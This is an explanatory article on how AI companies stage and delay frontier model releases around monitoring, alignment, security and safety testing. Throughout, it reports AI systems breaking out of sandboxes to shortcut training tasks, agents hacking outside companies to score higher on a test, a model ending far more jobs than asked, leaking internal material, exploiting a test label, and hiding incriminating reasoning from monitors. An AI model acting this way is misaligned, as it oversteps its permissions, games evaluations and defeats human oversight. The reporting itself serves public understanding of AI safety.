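# How AI companies pace model releases around safety work

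## What it means to pace a model release

AI companies use "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing or staging a model's development or release so that safety work can keep up. It applies to frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, and to the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The delay may last a day or months, and it may come around training, before the company's own staff use the model, before a few chosen outsiders get access, or before public release. The term became common only in the summer of 2026, but some of the practice is older. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in internal use and testing for about six months before launching it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026).

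### The path of one model

Claude Mythos Preview is a good release to trace because Anthropic published dates and details for much of the model's path to release in its *System Card* (2026). A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards.

The path to release starts with pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. For Mythos Preview, this was a mix of public web pages, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. A company can also delay pretraining itself. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 over safety and security concerns, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges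 AI guardrails*. Unlike a later delay, a delay at this stage means the more capable model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can misuse it, steal it or lose control of it.

Post-training comes next and includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it according to scores on the results. Some of those tasks involve running code or operating a computer, so the model is already acting on computer systems during training. In about 0.01% of its training episodes, Mythos Preview got around the network restrictions on its training environment, reached the internet and downloaded data that let it shortcut the task. A company can postpone an RL run or stop one partway, as OpenAI did for two weeks in the summer of 2026.

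Developers begin safety testing during training, using saved snapshots of the model. They also test a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards (protections against misuse of a model or harmful action by it), to see what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff and systems use the model, often before its public release. Anthropic used to allow this as soon as its in-training tests indicated that a snapshot was ready. For Mythos Preview, it first restricted access for 24 hours because of early signs of a large jump in capability. Only a small testing group could use the model during that time, while alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen quick checks. Research leaders reviewed the findings and opened the model to wider internal use on 24 February 2026. OpenAI later added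 an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, which it describes in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra.

On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced a limited release, meaning access for selected outside users only. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic did not sell access to the general public because it judged that the model's skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws would help attackers too much. It noted that its own release policy did not require this decision.

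GPT-6 Astra moved closer to general release, meaning availability to any customer or member of the public. OpenAI gave it first to a limited set of organisations in September 2026 and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even in the general release, OpenAI reserved the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

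In practice, the process is less orderly than this list of stages. Some outside pilot users had early versions of Mythos Preview before the April announcement, and Anthropic changed the model's training several times because of problems during internal use.

### The work a delay makes room for

Delaying a release does not by itself make a model safer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) divides the work the company wants time for into monitoring, alignment and security.

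Monitoring means that people and automated systems review what a model does, and where possible its reasoning, and can stop it. A company may be able to notice a problem without being able to stop it. For example, a system that reads transcripts afterwards can alert staff that a model searched for passwords the night before, but stopping the search while it happens requires a system that runs alongside the model and has permission to interrupt it.

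Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight, so that harmful or unauthorised actions are less likely. A standard target is reward hacking, where a model scores well in training without doing the task. Mythos Preview's downloads are an example.

Security measures limit what the model can reach, through steps such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and protect its weights from theft, through steps such as encryption. OpenAI listed all three steps among its measures in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

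These jobs need to be done at different stages. Weights need protection from the moment they exist, and monitoring has to be in place before a model starts using tools in RL training. Alignment work can start even earlier. OpenAI, for example, attributes some of Astra's improvements to the composition of the pretraining data. A company that waits until just before release to slow down can add filters and monitor the model more closely, but it can't redo the alignment work done in pretraining without training the model again.

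Progress on one job also doesn't guarantee progress on the others. OpenAI found Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor, because Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning.

### Harm before release, and release that nobody can undo

An AI model can cause harm before any customer uses it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

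Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it ended every similar job at the company. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public web page, against the user's intent. The 24-hour check had caught none of the most concerning behaviour. Anthropic says this was because the check included too few long, realistic working sessions and because the short window steered staff towards the most blatant failures. The company still thinks the check is worthwhile and plans to repeat it.

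*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argued that the companies building the most advanced AI systems will always be the first to use them, and that this use appeared to be ungoverned. Delaney and colleagues explain why using a powerful model inside an AI company is risky. The model and the employees using it often have access to training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls and the weights themselves. Some staff work with helpful-only versions, and outsiders see little of what goes on. A model or a malicious employee could corrupt the training of the next model. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives the example of a model altering the results of AI safety research. This is a particular problem for pacing, because the company would then be deciding when to release a model based on evidence that the model had tampered with. For reasons like these, OpenAI's *Preparedness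 Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the framework's highest danger level, regardless of release plans.

A company's options after release depend on where the model's weights are. Most frontier models from the large American companies are hosted, which means customers send requests to the company's computers and get answers back, while the weights stay on those computers. The company can block a user, add a misuse classifier (a separate program that detects and can block harmful requests or answers), replace the model with a corrected version or switch it off. These steps prevent further damage but don't reverse what has already been done.

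Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines, and retrain it to remove its refusals. The company can't withdraw the downloaded copies or control how people use them, so it has to finish any safety work the release depends on before it publishes the weights.

Theft has the same result, but without the developer's decision. Delaney and colleagues point out that stolen weights leave the developer's control entirely. They also think a model in internal use would be no easier for outsiders to steal than one already on sale, and possibly harder. But delaying a release doesn't remove the risk of theft, because the weights sit on the company's servers either way and only security work protects them.

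### Three things that headlines run together

Delaying a release, delaying training and pausing AI development in general are different acts, and news reports often blur them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the company slowing the model's development and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, well before any release. A month later Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, described an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a call for companies to slow their "rollout" of powerful tools, although Amodei had asked for slower improvement in what the models can do.

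If a company delays only a model's release, its staff may still be using the model every day, possibly to build the next one. The delay gives the public more time without slowing the company's own work. Delaying training holds back the capability itself, and it need not delay any product. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes several options from the AI Futures Project, a research group that has worked on pacing policy. In one, a company stops improving its best models for a while and uses all its computing power to serve customers. In another, it can release its newest models as soon as they are finished, but for AI research it may use only models that lag behind them, by nine months in the group's example.

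A general pause would stop development across the whole field, and hardly anyone running a frontier company supports one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are large and that safe AI is possible to build. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. The two disagree mostly about how long safety work will take. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low needs many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. On that view, a company that paces itself for a few months helps, but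 not nearly enough.

### How "pacing" became the word

On 28 July 2026, a week after the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automating AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. In an early count, 546 signatures came from Anthropic (roughly a tenth of its staff), 350 from OpenAI, and 199 from Google,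 including DeepMind.

The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought that distinguishing "pacing" from older terms like pause, slowdown and shutdown let people sign who would never have backed a halt. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Its mild wording annoyed Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligent AI could well wipe out humanity. He called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but still an understatement, and doubted that "security measures" would do much against machines that improve themselves.

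OpenAI used the word in the title of its 18 August post announcing the two-week training pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time the company had halted any part of development over safety. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws used the phrase too, in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026) urging the companies to work together to "pace the frontier".

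Amodei's own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), followed on 12 September and gives two reasons for Amodei's change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident. It did minimal damage, but Amodei argues that a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could have been catastrophic, and worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

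Amodei saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show the failures that researchers need to study, so Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if used well.

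The essay proposes three steps. First, each company would bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to doing this whether or not other companies did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek terms with authoritarian states. Amodei writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

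It is less clear what pacing does commit a company to. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means" in operation, and adds that endorsing the idea is much easier than defending any particular mechanism for it. Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported a usable interpretation from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. She said pacing means that companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, by choice or because they have to, rather than waiting for a fixed period. How much time is enough depends on the bars, which each company has mostly set for itself.

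## Company rules on when a model may be released

Companies set out most of these rules in published safety frameworks. A framework defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen a model's protections. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later. Both were voluntary at first, but some laws now require large developers to have similar frameworks.

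METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared AI companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One feature the policies share is a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the protections against it are ready. OpenAI still has a version of that commitment, but Anthropic gave up most of its own in February 2026.

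### From a test result to a decision

Under OpenAI's procedure, staff first run automated tests on every frontier model the company plans to release, and on any internal agent that substantially advances what AI can do. For each test, OpenAI has already chosen a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available tools, to find out what a capable attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after the tests end.

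The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, which compares them with the threshold. The group also considers how reliable the tests were, and it can ask for slower tests, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies by outside evaluators. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore takes judgement, even when its score is above the chosen mark, and two careful groups could disagree about the same scores.

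If the group thinks the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a report on the safeguards. They list the ways the release could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For each one, they describe the safeguard, the evidence that it works and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, more testing, stronger safeguards or a more restricted release. OpenAI wants any further measures the group recommends to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

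The group only advises, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. That person can accept the remaining risk, reject the group's advice or act without waiting for it. The same person appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board of directors is the main check on that power and can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports.

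It is less clear who now assesses the risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects. Constantin's article raises the concern that no single team has an overall view of the risks any more, which would leave Jain and the advisory group to form one.

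Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether training or release can go ahead. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees how the company pursues its public mission.

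Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and doesn't have to finish one before each release. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it adds a separate analysis. For a model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research. Staff could therefore use such a model for weeks before the analysis is published.

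### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no real precedent.

In biology and chemistry, a High model could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. A Critical model could help an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known pathogens, or could carry out the whole process itself using laboratory equipment. In self-improvement, a High model would help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A Critical model could fully automate AI research. One sign of this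 would be the company making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it passes either of two tests. The first is whether it can, without human help, develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The second test is whether the model can invent and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal. A High model passes neither test but can automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the search for useful flaws.

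A High rating delays different stages of a model's use depending on the category. All three categories require stronger security. A model rated High in biology also needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it to outsiders. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protections against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For self-improvement, a High rating specifies only security controls, so once OpenAI had secured a model that greatly speeds up AI research, it could use that model throughout the company.

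*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, objects that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This is mostly fair, though the framework also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category. That report is required only in connection with the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction, which OpenAI was still studying rather than formally tracking. The critique also says the framework "isn't much of a commitment", and OpenAI's leaders do have a lot of discretion, since they judge both whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

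A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development as well as before release, because it can do harm before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) makes this point about unauthorised actions by the model itself. Cybersecurity poses an extra problem because a model that can break out of its test environment or get past monitoring could defeat the tools OpenAI relies on to detect every other danger.

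OpenAI's rule for all three categories is to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025, did not specify any, and OpenAI expected to update it before one of its models reached Critical. The 2025 critique had already pointed out that OpenAI hadn't worked out how it would respond to Critical models.

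On 1 September 2026, OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating, apparently with version 2 still in force. It had paused some training and built protections for Astra that it judged sufficient for release. Read strictly, the rule called for a halt until a Critical standard existed. OpenAI instead continued some of the work under tighter controls and published a series of posts describing the safeguards for that one model. That may have been a sensible way to handle Astra, but outsiders still have no standard for checking the next Critical model.

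### The promised revision

OpenAI had said two weeks earlier that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework. On 18 August it promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress.

Parts of a new approach have come out since. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration for now and said it was working on a framework to turn the practices into rules.

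OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers how the company contains models during research, tests their alignment and watches their behaviour during internal use, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release. The company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. This goes well beyond version 2, which for High models dealt mainly with what had to be ready before release.

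No version 3 of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December, however. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal compliance, with risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control as well as for weapons and cyberattacks. But OpenAI's rules on when development must stop, who advises and who can overrule the chief executive are in the Preparedness Framework. Until the company writes the new training requirements into that document or a successor, it can change them with another post.

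### Two releases that met the rules in 2025

Both companies first had to apply their stricter rules to a major release in 2025, and each turned on safeguards and released its model.

OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. By its own later account, it also described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding testing, working with outside experts and adding security controls. In July it released ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and rated it High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

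The framework encourages staff to start on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. OpenAI did this for cybersecurity later in 2025. GPT-5 scored 27% in August on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a prepared system, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In December the company told Axios that it was planning as though every new model could reach the High threshold. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High.

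Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. Anthropic had published its plans for the protections in October 2024, and they are included in Anthropic (2026), a public log of changes to the policy. It intended to vet users who needed looser restrictions, run misuse classifiers on requests and answers in real time, review conversations more slowly afterwards, and respond quickly when somebody found a way around the protections. The security plans included requiring more than one person to approve access to the model weights.

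On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic also made the security part of ASL-3 easier to meet. The standard had already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the model. The argument about risk is reasonable, but a standard does little to constrain the timing of releases if the company can narrow it a week before relying on it.

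In these cases the thresholds worked mostly as deadlines. Safety staff knew what they had to finish and could start work before the model arrived. Anthropic considers this one of the policy's successes and calls it a "forcing function". Neither release shows what the companies would have done if the safeguards hadn't been ready and a competitor had been about to launch.

### Anthropic's promise and its 2026 rewrite

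Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) retained the company's original public commitment not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards fell behind, the company would have to delay training or release.

Anthropic loosened the surrounding rules over the years without dropping that promise. In October 2024 it replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement to make an overall case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It had finished one round of testing three days late, and argued that a short interval made staff rush.

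By early 2026 the thresholds were becoming hard to apply. On 10 February Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". On 24 February it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

The rewrite removed Anthropic's promise to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever other companies did. It also dropped the lists of controls that future models would need, which Anthropic had come to find too rigid. A two-column table of protections replaces both. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low.

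The columns differ most on models that could automate AI research. Under the industry column, a company would need a strong argument that even users backed by the most capable states could not cause a catastrophe with the model or its stolen weights. It would also need controls that would probably have to constrain its own chief executive. In its own column, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its internal AI development, alignment assessments and published reports. This is substantial work, but Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

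Two new kinds of document support the plan. One of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress on the goals and says they are "not hard commitments", but it tries not to weaken them just because it can't reach them. By April it had met two of them. It had launched its experimental security projects and finished an internal study of how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

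In its Risk Reports, Anthropic is meant to tell outsiders how dangerous it thinks its models are after all its protections, and why it believes the benefits justify going ahead. It must acknowledge a significant risk even when it thinks competitors would create much the same risk anyway. An outside review is compulsory only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out information a safety researcher would need. The Trust can also ask for a review.

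Anthropic made the change because it believes the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

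Critics of the rewrite accused Anthropic of breaking a commitment. Anthropic responds that it always meant the policy to be a living document and that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. Readers of version 3.0 found the second point unclear, so Anthropic stated in version 3.1 that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when the policy doesn't require it.

The defence is only partly convincing. Anthropic did publish and explain the change, which is different from quietly ignoring a rule. But any company can pause without a policy. People valued the old promise because it seemed to commit Anthropic in advance to stopping even when that would be most expensive, and the company removed it before that situation arose. In Anthropic's favour, it has since held back models when no rule required it to, including Claude Mythos Preview. The current table has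 no threshold for cyberattacks, so a decision like that one depends entirely on the judgement of the people in charge.

Anthropic has revised the text four more times. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified the threshold for automated research. On 29 April, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, on 26 May, changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

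The latest known version, 3.4 from 8 July, lets Anthropic restrict the fully unredacted Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with ordinary clearance could read them. It also changes the threshold for automated research again. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress as a whole doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and is likely to accelerate further.

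Under the second test, AI tools could make research dramatically faster without crossing the threshold, as long as something else slowed progress by as much. Anthropic wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and it considers a steady overall pace evidence against that. The policy's remaining commitments to delay apply only to models that cross this threshold, which Anthropic calls "highly capable", so the definition affects release timing.

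### What competitors can change

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic commits to delaying development and release in two cases. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures. It will then delay until its own are at least as good.

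That leaves out the case in between, where several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic is not required to delay in that case, although it rewrote the policy to prepare for it. If Anthropic goes ahead and its justification depends heavily on the risks that other companies create anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. In every other case, the two executives' approval is enough.

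OpenAI's framework makes safeguards compulsory but allows OpenAI to lower them if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor, which requires little if the competitor has hardly any safeguards.

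| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What holds up a release | A High or Critical model without sufficient safeguards | A highly capable model, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close competitors have strong safety measures |
| What holds up development | A Critical model, until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level | The same two situations |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
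| Who else has a say | The board can reverse the decision | The board and the Trust must approve if the case depends heavily on competitors' risks |
| Can a competitor loosen the rule? | Yes, but OpenAI must stay more protective than the competitor | Yes; a close and careless competitor removes the duty to delay |

Both sets of rules require a company to know things that its competitors have little reason to reveal, such as how capable their unreleased models are or how well their safeguards work. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A company that wants to release a model can interpret this uncertainty in its own favour, especially under Anthropic's appendix, where the duty to delay applies only when there is clear or strong evidence.

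Anthropic and OpenAI now both favor common rules. Anthropic would prefer that outside bodies decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point for safety standards that all developers would share.

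## Safety testing and the time it gets

A test result can start, lengthen or end a delay. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its work on Astra after concluding that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. A delay lengthens when testers get past a safeguard and staff have to repair and retest it. It ends when the company is satisfied that the model is below a threshold, or that the safeguards are good enough for a model above it.

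### When testers cannot rule a danger out

One success is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, even if every later attempt fails. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turned them into a working attack.

Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one, because a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt, the wrong tools or too little computing time. Testers therefore check whether the model fails at an easier task that a dangerous model ought to manage. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model sees laboratory measurements for about half of a set of small changes to a human protein and has to predict the measurements for the rest. Designing a new pathogen is a far more open-ended problem, so OpenAI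 takes a poor score as a sign that the model is not close to the Critical level. Astra scored 0.40, below the warning mark of 0.60 that OpenAI had provisionally set. A perfect score would be 1.

This reasoning works only when the model fails the easier task. If the model does well, the testers can no longer use the result to rule out the dangerous ability, though they haven't shown that the model has it.

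Refusals can also leave doubt about what a model can do. Astra scored 63% on OpenAI's set of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological threat, well below OpenAI's 80% threshold. But the model refused many of the questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether it knew the answer. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%, so Astra's real ability could be anywhere between the two figures.

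With that adjustment, Astra scored above the mark on three of four such tests, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution. The company said that laboratory studies of how much a model helps people with real experiments could still change the conclusion.

A result like this can be enough for a company to delay a model's release, because releasing a dangerous model without safeguards could kill people, while delaying a harmless one loses the company some time and money. The study that would settle the question may take longer than the company wants to wait.

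A company doesn't have to resolve the uncertainty before release, though. OpenAI with Astra, like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, assumed that the model was over the threshold and applied the stricter safeguards. This approach delays release until the safeguards are ready, which may mean no delay if they already exist from an earlier release. Doubt about the highest level is harder to handle because a company may have no safeguards ready for it. Writing about OpenAI's next release in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that the new models deserved the highest rating, Critical, in biology but was "not so confident that they don't".

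### What takes the time

Companies spend some of this time replacing tests that are no longer useful. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it no longer distinguishes between them. A saturated test also can't rule anything out, since every new model passes. For Astra, OpenAI retired both of the automated tests it had used to identify High models in cybersecurity, including its internal capture-the-flag exercise.

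Astra scored 100% on one of the public tests that replaced them, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. In this test, a model has to exploit known flaws in a browser component, so part of the score may have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI built another version of the test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended.

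New biology tests need even more preparation. OpenAI obtained unpublished results from outside laboratories, so that no model could have seen the answers, and surveyed 14 external experts to help it decide what scores should cause concern. It still calls these thresholds preliminary. Staff found a flaw in one of the tests being replaced by reading transcripts. The model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one did. Some interim versions inferred this from a label in the test software containing "single_true".

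OpenAI had started work on replacement tests before it began testing Astra. A company that starts this early can build the tests while the model is still in training, so they need not delay the release. If it waits until the old tests saturate, it must either delay the release longer or base its decision on tests that no longer measure much.

Expert assessment is slow because the tests can run for many hours and people have to check the results. When OpenAI tested Astra on real software, its security experts supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but they could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the real product's protections, so the first result alone would have overstated what Astra had done. They had it try again on the official release, which took another 12 hours.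 The experts' checking took time on top of those 41 hours.

The safeguards need testing too. Red-teamers act as attackers and look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. Developers can train the model to resist these jailbreaks, but it may learn to recognise those particular prompts without becoming harder to fool in general. OpenAI checks for this by taking half the prompts in some tests from an automated attacker that it did not use in training. It also retries jailbreaks from earlier rounds, in case a new model has become vulnerable to them again.

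Retesting finds problems. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were less resistant to jailbreaks than before, so it changed what they would refuse in high-risk areas. Mowshowitz thought this only partly fixed the problem.

Late changes to a model also complicate safety testing. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude 3.7 that it runs a suite of safety evaluations once its models are fully trained. These evaluations measure the finished model but add to the time before release. Tests on earlier snapshots can overlap with training, but the model may change afterwards. The Decoder reported in 2025 that a former OpenAI technical employee called relying on snapshots bad practice, while the company said they were nearly identical to the final models.

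OpenAI's findings on Astra partly support the former employee. The model became better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning over the course of RL training, which makes that reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. Testers who had measured only an early snapshot would have underestimated the problem. A small final adjustment may well leave most results intact, but confirming that requires rerunning at least some of the tests.

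### From six months to a few days

GPT-4 had about six months of testing before its launch in March 2023, and people judged later releases against that standard. Testers found some of its worrying capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025).

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, in the spring of 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported (in an article republished by the Sun Journal) that testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before the tests began. One person told the paper, "We basically failed at the process."

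A member of the preparedness team gave the Post a more favourable account. The team had anticipated the problem and agreed a fallback plan with company leaders in April. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed the tests for weeks, arranged for human evaluators to be ready in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to review the results. The team member thought a week had been enough to complete the tests, but said the team told itself afterwards, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised more time in future.

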